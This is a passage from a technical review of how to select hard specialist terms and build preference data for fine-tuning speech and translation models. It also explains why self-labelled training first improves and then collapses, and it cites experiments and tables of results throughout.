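When there is no correct version to compare with, another option is to ask a language model which texts will be difficult, but this has worked badly in translation. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that difficulty ratings from Cohere's Command A model had a correlation of only about 0.12 with difficulty as measured by human ratings of translation quality. Picking the texts that Command A rated most difficult worked only slightly better than picking at random, and picking the longest texts worked better than either. A smaller model trained to predict difficulty did much better than random selection. These tests covered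 whole texts, so they don't directly show how well a model can predict which terms it will get wrong.

Models have done better at spotting possible mistakes in work they are producing. In Yamashita, Nemoto and colleagues' method, Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts both speech and text, writes a transcript and then lists the words that look like misheard specialist terms. The prompt describes the field and includes four examples. On medical speech, the model flagged 86% of its errors on specialist terms, but only 52% of the positions it flagged were errors.

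| How the method selects words to check | Errors on specialist terms found | Flagged positions that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| Every word | 99.1% | 8.1% |
| Names of people, places, drugs and so on | 81.7% | 29.5% |
| Words to which the model gave a low probability | 65.3% | 49.4% |
| Words the model flags as misheard terms | 86.0% | 51.9% |

The model needed both the recording and the transcript to do this well. A version given only the recording found 23% of the errors on specialist terms, and one given only a finished transcript found 66%.

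Yamashita and colleagues used the flags to look up similar-sounding terms in a medical dictionary, not to choose training data. The model then processed the audio again with up to ten suggested terms, and its error rate on specialist terms fell from 41.4% to 28.1%. The same flags could help a team choose terms for a person to check. About half of the checks would be unnecessary, and about one in seven errors on specialist terms would go unflagged.

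### Rare words that the model also gets wrong

Choosing words that are both rare and mistranscribed by the model avoids labelling rare words that it already transcribes correctly. In *Zero-shot Context Biasing with Trie-based Decoding using Synthetic Multi-Pronunciation*, Liu, Peng and Chng (2025) started with the 209,200 words outside the 5,000 most common in LibriSpeech. They ran Whisper Large-v3 without any word list and kept only the rare words that it transcribed incorrectly at least once.

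Their figures show how much the second condition matters. On LibriSpeech's easier test set, Whisper's error rate was 9.9% for rare words and 1.9% for common ones. On the harder set, the rates were 17.6% and 3.4%. Whisper was about five times as likely to get a rare word wrong, but it still got most of them right. A team that labelled every rare word would mostly be labelling words Whisper already got right. It would also miss most of Whisper's errors, because common words are so much more numerous. The easier set had 46,815 common words and 5,761 rare ones, so the error rates imply about 900 errors on common words and 570 on rare ones.

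Liu and colleagues generated 18 synthetic recordings of each selected word, in different voices, and noted how Whisper misspelled it. They didn't train Whisper on these words. Instead, during recognition, their program favours both the correct spelling and the misspellings, then replaces any misspelling with the correct word. This lowered the error rate on rare words from 9.9% to 5.7% on the easier set and from 17.6% to 9.9% on the harder one.

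A list of terms is not yet training data, because a model learns a term from sentences that contain it. Yamashita, Nagatsuka and colleagues used several language models to write sentences around each term on their strict list, then converted the best sentences into synthetic speech. They scored each candidate sentence s by

S(s) = α · (new words / length) + β · (perplexity) + γ · (specialist terms / length)

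"New words" are those that do not occur in the sentences already selected. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a sentence. The program rescales each of the three quantities to between 0 and 1, then weights them 6:3:1.

Many pipelines discard sentences with high perplexity as unnatural, but this can also remove technical language. For example, the air traffic sentence "Captain Lee informs Denver zone Hotel-Seven for Airbus Two Hundred" had a perplexity of about 14,550 even though it is fluent in that domain.

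The table shows error rates on specialist terms before and after fine-tuning a version of Whisper on 50 hours of this synthetic speech.

| Training text | Air traffic control | Court hearings | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 85.6% | 74.8% |
| Earlier method: sentences on the subject | 82.5% | 72.8% | 65.4% |
| Sentences built around terms, random selection | 47.8% | 43.9% | 36.0% |
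| Sentences built around terms, highest-scoring selection | 40.5% | 36.8% | 32.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the steps before scoring. The earlier method produced text on the right subject that rarely included the terms, although it also lacked other features of the newer pipeline, such as paraphrasing. The term lists came from the test transcripts, so the results apply to a team that already knows which words its users will say. That is realistic for an airline or hospital with its own word lists, but less so for a general recogniser.

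### The SalamandraTA experiment

The speech studies do not directly test whether training on hard terms works better than training on easy ones. Liao and Melero (2026) tested this for translation in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's SalamandraTA family of translation models. The model receives a text and a glossary, and must use the glossary's terms in its translation.

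Liao and Melero give the example of "pull request", which Spanish-speaking developers keep in English but a general translation system may translate as "solicitud de extracción". Readers can understand the translation, but it isn't the term they see in their software. A training example with this glossary entry helps teach the model to use the glossary, because the model may not produce the required term without it. If the model would have written the required term anyway, the example teaches it little, because it can get the example right without using the glossary.

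Their filter therefore keeps only examples in which the model's usual translation conflicts with the glossary:

1. An earlier release of SalamandraTA translates each sentence with no glossary in the prompt.
2. A program checks whether the translation contains every required term. Its matching is lenient, so differences in capital letters, punctuation and spacing do not count as errors.
3. If all the terms are there, the example is easy and the filter discards it. If at least one is missing, the example is hard and the filter keeps it.

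The filter has no score or threshold to tune. But the matcher does not recognise synonyms, so a correct translation counts as a miss if it uses a different term from the glossary's. A hard example here is one where the model doesn't follow the glossary by default, even if its translation is correct.

The sentences came from EMEA, a collection of translated documents about medicines. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, picked out the specialist terms in each sentence and their counterparts in the existing translation. About 994,000 examples in 19 translation directions passed the quality checks. The filter then discarded the 47.5% in which SalamandraTA already produced all the required terms. That share was 68% for German-to-English but only 36% for Spanish-to-Hungarian.

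Liao and Melero then trained the same base model on six mixtures. Each contained 76,000 terminology examples (4,000 per translation direction) and the same 682,431 examples of other tasks. Only the share of hard terminology examples differed. Five mixtures had fixed shares from 0% to 100%, and the sixth used a random sample of the unfiltered data, about 52% of which was hard. The test set contained 1,589 occurrences of required terms in translations from English into German, Spanish and Russian. The table shows the percentage that each model translated as the glossary required.

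| Share of hard examples | German | Spanish | Russian | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1% | 80.1% | 70.5% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 90.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 91.0% | 88.1% | 79.6% | 86.3% |
| Random sample (about 52%) | 93.0% | 88.3% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 75% | 93.0% | 89.9% | 84.3% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 90.9% | 86.2% | 89.9% |

Replacing all the easy examples with hard ones raised term accuracy by 11.2 points. Replacing the first quarter accounted for 8 of those points. All five mixtures with hard examples also scored slightly higher than the all-easy one on chrF, a measure of general translation quality that compares short sequences of characters in a translation with those in a reference.

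The filter's advantage over random sampling was much smaller, at 1.3 points. Liao and Melero explain that EMEA already contains many hard examples, so a random sample does too. That is probably part of the reason, but the random sample also scored 2.2 points higher than the 50% mixture, which had almost the same share of hard examples. Each mixture seems to have had only one training run, and the reported significance tests account for chance in the choice of test sentences, not for variation between training runs. Such variation could explain the 1.3-point lead, but it is much less likely to explain the 11-point difference between easy and hard examples.

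The filter should matter more when hard examples are scarce. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of Cohere's translation model made no major errors on more than 90% of its training documents. A random sample of those documents would be mostly easy examples, and in Liao and Melero's experiment accuracy was lowest for such mixtures.

The largest gain was in Russian, at 15.7 points, even though the terminology examples contained no Russian. The model seems to have learned to follow a glossary and to have applied this to a new language. The subject also changed. The training terms were medical, and *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test was in information technology. Russian had the lowest accuracy to begin with, and so the most room to improve, which means its larger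 gain does not prove that hard examples help most in unfamiliar languages. As a share of the original errors, the reductions were similar: 53% for Russian, 54% for Spanish and 48% for German.

The experiment used one source of terminology, one amount of data and three test languages. Liao and Melero used a single model to select the hard examples once, before training. As the policy learns, some of those examples become easy and add little to further training. Repeating the filter during training might work better, but they did not test this. The results also concern only glossaries included in the prompt. They don't show that training on hard examples teaches a model to recall specialist terms without a glossary.

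### From term selection to preference training

Liao and Melero's model selects its own training examples but does not label them. The correct terms come from existing translations, glossaries or Gemma. The model is trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so it learns to imitate one correct translation of each text and is not shown a rejected one.

Most of the speech studies don't use preference training either. Yamashita, Nagatsuka and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on correct transcripts, and He and Toda trained a separate model to correct a recogniser's mistakes. One exception is *Enhancing Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Bifocal Preference Optimization* (2024), which applies DPO to a recogniser that uses both sound and video. It creates rejected answers by altering correct transcripts or distorting the recording, but it does not select pairs by the terms they contain.

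Research on translation comes closer to combining term selection with preference training. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) trains on corrected translations of terms with more than one possible meaning. *Command A Translate* (Kocmi, Arkhangorodsky and colleagues, 2025) filters training texts by difficulty before preference training, and *North Small Translate* extends this approach. It keeps documents that the model translates badly and uses DPO to train the model to prefer corrected translations to its own drafts. It also includes preference pairs about terminology, but other models find the errors and write the corrections. The terms in those pairs are names that a language model picks out of a document, whether or not they are rare or hard for the model being trained.

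No published study appears to combine selecting rare or hard terms, having the policy label its own answers about them, and training on those labels with DPO.

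## How does a selected term become a preference pair?

Selecting a term shows that the model needs help with it, but doesn't supply the correct rendering. If the model has never learned it, the rendering has to come from another source, such as a reference document, a translator, a stronger model or a glossary.

A model may translate "pull request" into Spanish as "solicitud de extracción" instead of using developers' usual wording. To turn the term into a preference pair, a pipeline needs a sentence that contains it, one translation with the developers' wording, one without that wording, and a good reason to trust the label.

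### Answers written with and without a document

A model can often find a fact in a text even when it couldn't have recalled that fact from memory. *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs from this difference by having the same model answer a question twice, once with the relevant document in its prompt and once without.

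They tested TinyLlama 1.1B and two Llama 2 models, all of which are now old. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,780 questions about Wikipedia articles, and answered a third of them to show the models how to answer from a document. For each question, the model then wrote a main answer y* with the document by always taking the most probable token. It also sampled ten more answers with the document and ten without. A separate small network estimated the probability c that two answers contradict each other, which gave two averages:

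S_L = average of c(y*, y) over the ten sampled answers with the document

S_K = average of c(y*, y) over the ten answers without it

The pipeline drops a question if S_L is above 0.5, because the model can't answer consistently even with the document, or if S_K is below 0.5, because the model already gives much the same answer unaided. Otherwise, y* becomes the chosen answer, and the unaided answer that contradicts it most becomes the rejected one. For a question about the lead single from Fiona Apple's album *Fetch the Bolt Cutters*, the chosen answer named "Shameika" and the rejected one named "Criminal".

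The second filter therefore selects hard questions and creates their labels in one step. It left 4,172 questions for the 1.1B model but 2,234 for the 13B model, which started with more knowledge.

Yeo and colleagues also built pairs without documents. They chose the answer most consistent with the model's other answers and rejected the least consistent one. The table shows how often each trained model beat or lost to its earlier version on about 200 new questions. GPT-4 judged the answers' truthfulness against the source document.

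| Model | Pairs made with documents | Pairs made without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 54.0% won, 16.0% lost | 35.2% won, 22.8% lost |
| 7B | 40.4% won, 9.9% lost | 25.4% won, 22.8% lost |
| 13B | 36.9% won, 12.0% lost | 27.5% won, 28.5% lost |

Agreement alone did not help the 13B model. Filtering also protected the models' other abilities. Training on all the questions lowered the 7B model's average on five general benchmarks from 53.1% to 50.9%, while the average was 53.3% after training on only the questions that passed the filter.

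The models had probably seen much of Wikipedia before, so the articles may have helped them recall facts more than learn new ones. Yeo and colleagues suggest testing the method on specialist material such as healthcare reports. For "pull request", a suitable document would be a Spanish manual for the software.

### Translators' corrections

Companies that pay translators to correct machine translations (post-editing) already have material for preference pairs. The machine's draft can be the rejected answer and the translator's version the chosen one.

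*Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* used such records to teach a model which of several valid translations fits the context. Its dictionary lists 27 German renderings of "transfer", including "Übertragung" for data, "Übergabe" for goods and "Weiterleitung" for a phone call. A program searched the records for sentences in which the draft and the correction used different renderings from the dictionary. This produced 123,518 training examples covering 3,579 English terms.

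Before fine-tuning, Tower, a 7B translation model, picked the translator's rendering 36.1% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected translations raised this to 53.7%. After fine-tuning, the model produced a valid rendering 94.4% of the time, so most of its remaining errors were wrong choices between valid renderings.

The researchers then tried further training with an imitation loss and a preference loss, each applied to the whole sentence, to the term's tokens alone, or to both. Applying both losses at both levels raised accuracy to 56.3%. The two imitation losses alone reached 55.8%, so the rejected translations added half a point at most, which could easily be chance with about 1,000 term examples in the test set. The effect may be small because many of the rejected answers were off-policy. The drafts came from several translation systems over several years, and the fine-tuned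 model repeated the original draft's mistake in only 34.4% of cases.

A dictionary raised the share of valid renderings from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a stronger model, from 86.9% to 98.2%, but the model chose the translator's rendering less often, 37.1% of the time compared with 43.5% without the dictionary. Unlike a list of 27 options, the corrections show which rendering a company's translators would use in a given sentence.

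*Tower+* (2025), which describes a later model in the same family, also used linguists' corrections as chosen translations. In its experiments, DPO gave little or no improvement in translation over fine-tuning. Weighted preference optimisation, a variant that gives more weight to pairs the current policy is likely to write, worked better.

### Word alignment as the score

A pipeline with no translators can collect translations from several systems and score them automatically. In Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024), in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, the score came from a word aligner, a program that links words in the source text to their counterparts in the translation:

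coverage = 100 × (source words with at least one link) / (all source words)

Wu and colleagues compared a human translation of each sentence with versions from ChatGPT and a commercial translation service. They scored each translation by coverage, the percentage of source words that the aligner links to it. If a source sentence has 20 words, and the aligner links 18 of them to one translation and 15 to another, the coverage scores are 90 and 75. They used the translation with the highest coverage as the chosen one and the one with the lowest as the rejected one.

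Three filters removed doubtful pairs. The program dropped a pair if the two scores were less than five points apart, or if the two translations were too similar in meaning (above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical). It also dropped a pair if the chosen translation seemed to copy the source text, because an aligner can easily link a word to itself. This left 20,074 training pairs across five languages, each matched with English.

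DPO on these pairs made a 13B translation model leave out less of the source text. Three volunteers compared translations from before and after training, using 100 Chinese sentences that the original model had translated especially badly. The share of translations with no omissions rose from 56% to 80%, and the share with no invented content rose from 64% to 76%. Overall quality scores on the full test set were mixed, with BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, rising slightly and COMET, a learned score, falling.

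Coverage can detect a missing term but may not detect a wrong one. An aligner may link "pull request" to "solicitud de extracción" as readily as to the wording developers use, and then both translations get the full score for the term.

### Pairs from a model's own corrections

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Translation with Self-Supervised Preference Data*, trained a model to find and correct its own mistakes. They started with translations in which human annotators had marked each error and its severity. GPT-4o added explanations and suggested corrections. After fine-tuning on this material and ordinary translations, the model could translate a new text, list the errors in its draft and write a better version. The two versions formed a preference pair, with the draft as the rejected translation and the better version as the chosen one. The model produced no pair if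 it found no errors.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on Chinese-to-English texts from ten fields. XCOMET is another learned quality score.

| Model | XCOMET |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on translations only | 90.3 |
| The same, then DPO on its best and worst samples as scored by XCOMET | 90.4 |
| Fine-tuned on translations and error data | 90.4 |
| The same, after one round of self-correction | 92.4 |
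| The same, after two rounds | 92.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 |

Pairing the best and worst of several sampled translations hardly helped, even though XCOMET supplied both the labels and the final score. Sun and colleagues argue that translations sampled from one model differ too little in quality. Correcting a draft produces a clearer contrast. In the first round, the model found more than 31,000 errors in the 12,800 drafts.

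The second round improved the score less than the first. Sun and colleagues trained separate copies of the model to translate and to find errors. The translator improved faster, so the error finder missed more of the translator's subtler mistakes. An equal mix of self-made pairs and GPT-4o's corrections reached 92.9 in one round, compared with 92.4 for self-made pairs alone and 92.3 for GPT-4o's corrections alone. No human evaluators judged these translations.

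The model labels its own drafts, but it learned to find errors from data produced by human annotators and GPT-4o. If neither that data nor its earlier training showed that Spanish-speaking developers say "pull request", the model will mark "solicitud de extracción" as correct and the term will never reach the training set.

### Cohere's post-edit pairs

Kocmi and colleagues used several models to build preference pairs for Cohere's North Small Translate. Difficulty sampling first removes the documents that an early version of the model translates well. The current model then drafts a translation of each remaining document, a judge model marks the errors, and a third model corrects them. These last two steps repeat until no major errors remain, up to a limit of ten rounds. The original draft becomes the rejected translation, and the final version becomes the chosen one.

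The pairs are close to on-policy because the rejected translation contains the current model's own mistakes and the chosen one is an edited version of the same text. The knowledge the model lacks comes from the judge and the corrector, so a term that neither knows will stay wrong.

On a 14-language test scored by a model, quality rose from 76.2% to 80.1% in the DPO stage. It was 80.0% after the next stage, reinforcement learning with a judge's scores as the reward. That stage lowered quality in a few languages with little training data, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. A short second round of DPO aimed at the remaining problems raised the score to 81.8%. The DPO data also included other kinds of pairs, so the post-edits may not account for the whole gain.

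Cohere's method for making glossary pairs needs no specialist knowledge. A language model finds the names in a document and their renderings in an existing translation. It proposes a different but equally valid rendering for each name and rewrites the translation to use the new ones. The prompt contains a glossary that requires the new renderings, so the rewritten translation is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. Both translations are good, but the label is correct because only the rewritten one follows the glossary.

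A model could do well on such data by copying every glossary entry into its answer. To prevent this, half of the glossaries also contain decoys, which are words related to the subject that don't occur in the text. In a test with glossaries, North Small Translate used 89.7% of the prescribed terms, compared with 68.7% for Command A+, Cohere's general model built on the same foundation. The much smaller Gemma 4 31B reached 92.1%. These pairs teach a model to follow a glossary, so someone still has to supply the right terms when the model is used.

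### A finished pair

Liao and Melero's filter and Cohere's small edits could be combined to produce a pair for "pull request" in four steps:

1. The model translates "Open a pull request before you merge the branch" without a glossary. It writes "solicitud de extracción", so the filter marks the term as hard.
2. The team looks up the term in the software's Spanish interface, which keeps it in English, and adds it to the glossary.
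3. A translator or a second model puts the required term into the draft. The article changes from "una" to "un", and the other words stay the same.
4. A program checks that the chosen translation contains the required term and that the rejected one doesn't.

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Translate into Spanish. Keep the term "pull request" in English. Text: Open a pull request before you merge the branch. |
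| Chosen | Abre un pull request antes de fusionar la rama. |
| Rejected | Abre una solicitud de extracción antes de fusionar la rama. |

A team that wants the model to remember the term without a glossary can leave the instruction about the term out of the prompt.

### One term among many tokens

DPO has no information about which words made one answer better. An answer's implicit reward is a sum over all its tokens:

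β · Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

Here yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it. In the finished pair, the opening "Abre" has the same context in both translations, so its contribution cancels exactly. The words after the term also appear in both translations, but in different contexts, so their contributions cancel only approximately.

Far fewer token log-ratios cancel when two systems translate a text independently. Suppose each translation has 200 tokens, and each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two sums then has a standard deviation of √400 × 0.1 = 2. If the decisive term contributes 1 to that difference, the other tokens can easily outweigh it.

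The other tokens can also weaken the update before the model has learned the term. DPO weights each pair in proportion to σ(−margin). If the term contributes 0.1 to the margin and the other tokens contribute 2.9, the margin is 3 and σ(−3) is 0.047. If only the term counted, σ(−0.1) would be 0.475, about ten times as large.

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much of the sum comes from common words and punctuation. In the HH-RLHF dataset, just 69 different tokens made up 55.1% of the text of the answers. They also accounted for 85.9% of the overlap between chosen and rejected answers. The method multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight:

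w(v) = 0 if token v makes up more than 0.2% of the answers' tokens, and 1 otherwise

The program counts the tokens once, across both answers in 4,000 training pairs. The mask covers about 50 tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma. These tokens stay in the model's context but no longer count directly towards the margin.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the mask raised the length-corrected win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 49.7% to 52.8%. The table shows the results of other masks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

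| Tokens masked | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 50.4% |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.2% |
| About 50 most frequent | 53.1% |
| About 100 most frequent | 42.7% |
| 50 at random | 50.2% |
| 50 low-frequency tokens | 49.6% |

The method's results depend heavily on the threshold. Masking half as many tokens or twice as many gave worse results than ordinary DPO, and part of the gain may come from reporting the best of three settings. A team would need to tune the threshold on its own data.

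Saini and colleagues ran their tests on general conversation, not terminology. A mask based on Spanish text would probably remove "de" and articles such as "la" from the finished pair but keep "pull", "request" and "solicitud", which is what a terminology team would want. But the masks for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also remove several single digits, and in a medical translation a digit may be the only difference between the right dose and the wrong one.

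The study of translators' corrections did the reverse in some runs, counting only the term's tokens. General translation quality fell when there was no loss on the whole sentence. Cohere's glossary pairs avoid much of this problem without a mask, because the two translations differ only in the terms. But Saini and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one, particularly when the two differed by only a few words. An imitation loss on the chosen answer counteracts this, and Sun and colleagues included one to keep training stable.

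### When the quality score and the glossary disagree

Many pipelines use a general quality score to label translation pairs. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2025), two models translated English articles into Slovene. When neither translation had an obvious fault, both were scored with CometKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference translation. If the scores differed by more than 0.05, the higher-scoring translation was labelled as chosen. These pairs made up 55% of the data. The rest came from simple rules for faults such as the wrong language or a missing ending. After DPO, the share of Wikipedia translations with language or formatting errors fell from 12% to 0.8%.

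Using a prescribed term can lower such a score. In Liao and Melero's English-to-Polish example, the glossary requires "klapa bagażnika" for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" has to repeat the term. Changing the second occurrence to "pokrywa bagażnika", which reads better but breaks the glossary, raised CometKiwi's score by 0.13. That is more than twice the gap that Vajda and colleagues required, so a pipeline with their rule would have marked the translation with the wrong term as chosen.

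The score is defensible, since a human editor would probably remove the repetition too, and the paper doesn't settle what the ideal translation would be. But CometKiwi consistently gave higher scores to edits that removed required terms, so Liao and Melero accepted an edit only if it raised the score without lowering term accuracy in the document. A pipeline that builds preference pairs could apply the same rule to its chosen translations.

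Cohere's results are consistent with this conflict. When North Small Translate reviewed and corrected its own translations, its general quality score rose from 83.6 to 84.4, but its score on a separate terminology test fell from 89.7 to 87.9. *It Takes Two* (Jaswal, 2025) likewise found that translations were better when a language model could decide from context how to handle the required terms than when the system enforced them strictly. The conflict probably affects only a minority of terms, because Jaswal's system still used 98.2% of the required terms in a 2025 shared task.

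Reinforcement learning can reward a model both for using the required terms and for general translation quality. Garcia Gilabert, Escolano and colleagues (2025) did this with an earlier SalamandraTA model in *Terminology-Constrained Translation from Monolingual Data Using GRPO*. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Liu, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *Lingua Custodia’s participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task*, also used GRPO to reward both, after fine-tuning on translations marked with the required terms.

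Liao and Melero compared their newer SalamandraTA, trained only with ordinary fine-tuning, with the earlier GRPO system on that shared task's test set. The newer model used 94.0% of the required terms and scored 69.4 on chrF, compared with 91.3% and 67.3 for the GRPO system. Liao and Melero acknowledge that this comparison is uncontrolled. The two systems also differed in their terminology data and in the other tasks they trained on, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning works better than reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show how well DPO would have worked on the same terms, because neither system trained on preference pairs.

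## Why does self-labelled training often improve and then collapse?

The most dependable term pairs draw on a source outside the policy, such as a glossary, a translator's correction or a stronger model. A self-labelling loop has no such source once it has used its seed labels. Its first rounds often improve quality, but in many experiments quality later falls while the model's own reward keeps rising. Researchers call such a fall "collapse" if it lasts.

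### Where the early gains come from

A model can't learn a fact from its own labels if it has never encountered that fact. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that self-labelling makes a model's existing knowledge easier to retrieve. A model writes one token at a time, and the most probable next token doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose an answer can begin with token A (60%) or token B (40%). After A, five continuations have a probability of 20% each, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 12%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always takes the most probable token starts with A and misses the 36% answer.

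Finding a model's most probable complete answer can be extremely slow, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. Training can then teach the model to produce such answers without drawing 50 samples.

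Sharpening is any training that moves probability towards answers with a higher self-reward, a score that comes from the model alone, such as an answer's log-probability or a judge's grade. It helps only if the answers with high self-reward are also the better ones. On a set of maths problems, correct answers from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. But the theory assumes this link, and without it sharpening still moves probability towards answers with high self-reward, even when they are worse.

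### How a small lead becomes near-certainty

The penalty behind RLHF and DPO measures the policy's distance from the reference model by KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own answers. As before, the best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the favoured answer has probability p and reward 1, and all others have reward 0, its new probability is

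p_new = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three possible answers, and β = 1. The model rewards the first answer, and the new policy becomes the reference model after each round.

| Round | Favoured answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
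| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Each round multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e, or about 2.7, whether or not that answer is right. If the second answer is correct, the model's chance of giving it falls from 35% to 4% because that answer started five points behind the favoured one.

If the original model had remained the reference throughout, the best solution would have stayed at 0.64. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but because the reference is reset every time, it doesn't limit the total distance. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on merging models during iterative DPO, lists a repeatedly updated reference model and noisy preferences among the conditions that can make such training unstable. A smaller β also makes the model change faster. With β = 0.1, a single round of perfect optimisation would take the favoured answer from 0.40 to above 0.999, although real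 training doesn't reach the perfect solution.

### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues prove that the process ends in certainty when a majority vote supplies the reward. Write ε for the total probability of all the other answers and α for e^(1/β). One complete update gives

ε_new = ε / ( α − (α − 1) · ε )

In the table, ε falls from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and 0.07. As ε gets smaller, the factor that multiplies it each round approaches 1/α, which is 0.37 here, so ε shrinks geometrically towards zero. The final policy gives only solutions that reach the initial majority answer, and their relative proportions are the same as in the reference model.

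The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that every update makes progress. As stated, it requires only that the majority answer's probability rise with each update, but the proof works only if each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the best solution. Otherwise the probability could keep rising and still level off below 1.

He and colleagues checked both assumptions by training on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. Over 50 steps, the majority answer's share of the votes rose from 7–15% to more than 98%, and the answer itself never changed.

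Suppose the favoured answer starts with probability 0.40 on every problem and is right on 60% of them, while on the rest the correct answer starts at 0.20. Average accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 32%. It rises to 57% after three rounds, and can approach but never pass 60%. Sharpening can therefore produce a large, fast gain followed by a plateau, without any new knowledge. This doesn't yet explain a fall, but the calculation treats every problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

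### Rise and fall in practice

This collapse occurred when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority-vote labels worked at least as well as the true answers on three competition benchmarks. As training continued, the model's answers agreed with its own majority vote more often, but the rewards matched the truth less often and benchmark accuracy fell.

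Better settings delayed the collapse but rarely prevented it. The team varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five kinds of self-reward, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The most stable combination for majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that each problem keeps its first majority answer. He and colleagues count a model as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards match the truth. If the majority answers had stayed the same, the rewards would have remained right wherever the first majority answer was right, so the majority answers must have changed. The checks on single problems could not reveal this, because they involved no training on other problems that could interfere.

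Another experiment suggests that heavy training can damage a model even when the labels stay fixed. The team collected votes on 1,024 problems once, then made 1,024 separate updates with them. The model's answers came to agree with one another completely, but its accuracy on all three benchmarks dropped to zero. Some of the votes were presumably right, so wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain a score of zero. However, the updates were much more aggressive than in normal training.

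How a model fails depends on what earns the reward. With majority voting, performance declined slowly, probably because the reward depends only on the final answer and not directly on the solution's wording or length. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, since the model can raise that reward by writing less. Rewarding the average certainty per token removes this incentive but led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and raises the average.

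The starting model also affected when training collapsed. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. In a related 1.5B model, already trained on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, more than 80% of the rewards were still correct at the end. Larger models did not always last longer, as Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed earlier than the 1.7B version. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under self-labelling also tended to gain more from training with true answers.

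To see whether the early gains came from corrected mistakes, He and colleagues trained the 1.7B model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens. On 22 problems, the model's usual answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two corrected cases, the sample with the highest reward had usually been right all along, as in the example with tokens A and B.

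Training on one problem can also help with another. The team picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and trained on each alone. The model then began to answer two other problems correctly, but sharpening had already corrected both in the previous test, so they were more likely than most to benefit from anything that made the model more confident.

### Why small datasets escape

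He and colleagues repeated the majority-vote training with between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

This happens even though training repeats every problem in the smallest set 600 times and goes through the largest set little more than once. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise 32 answers with small, local changes to its weights, but that hundreds of problems push it towards a change in general behaviour. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the starting model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

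A second possible reason is the training method, GRPO. Once all the samples for a problem agree, every reward equals the group's average and the problem no longer changes the model. The 32-problem runs reached near-complete agreement quickly, so the model may have stopped changing before training could harm it. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree.

Wrong labels didn't ruin a small training run either. The team selected 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, all the labels were still wrong, but accuracy on two of the benchmarks had improved. Training on a small dataset therefore seems safe for general ability, but the model still learned wrong answers to the 32 problems. That matters to a team labelling a few dozen specialist terms, because the purpose of its training is to teach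 the model those terms.

### From maths problems to preference pairs

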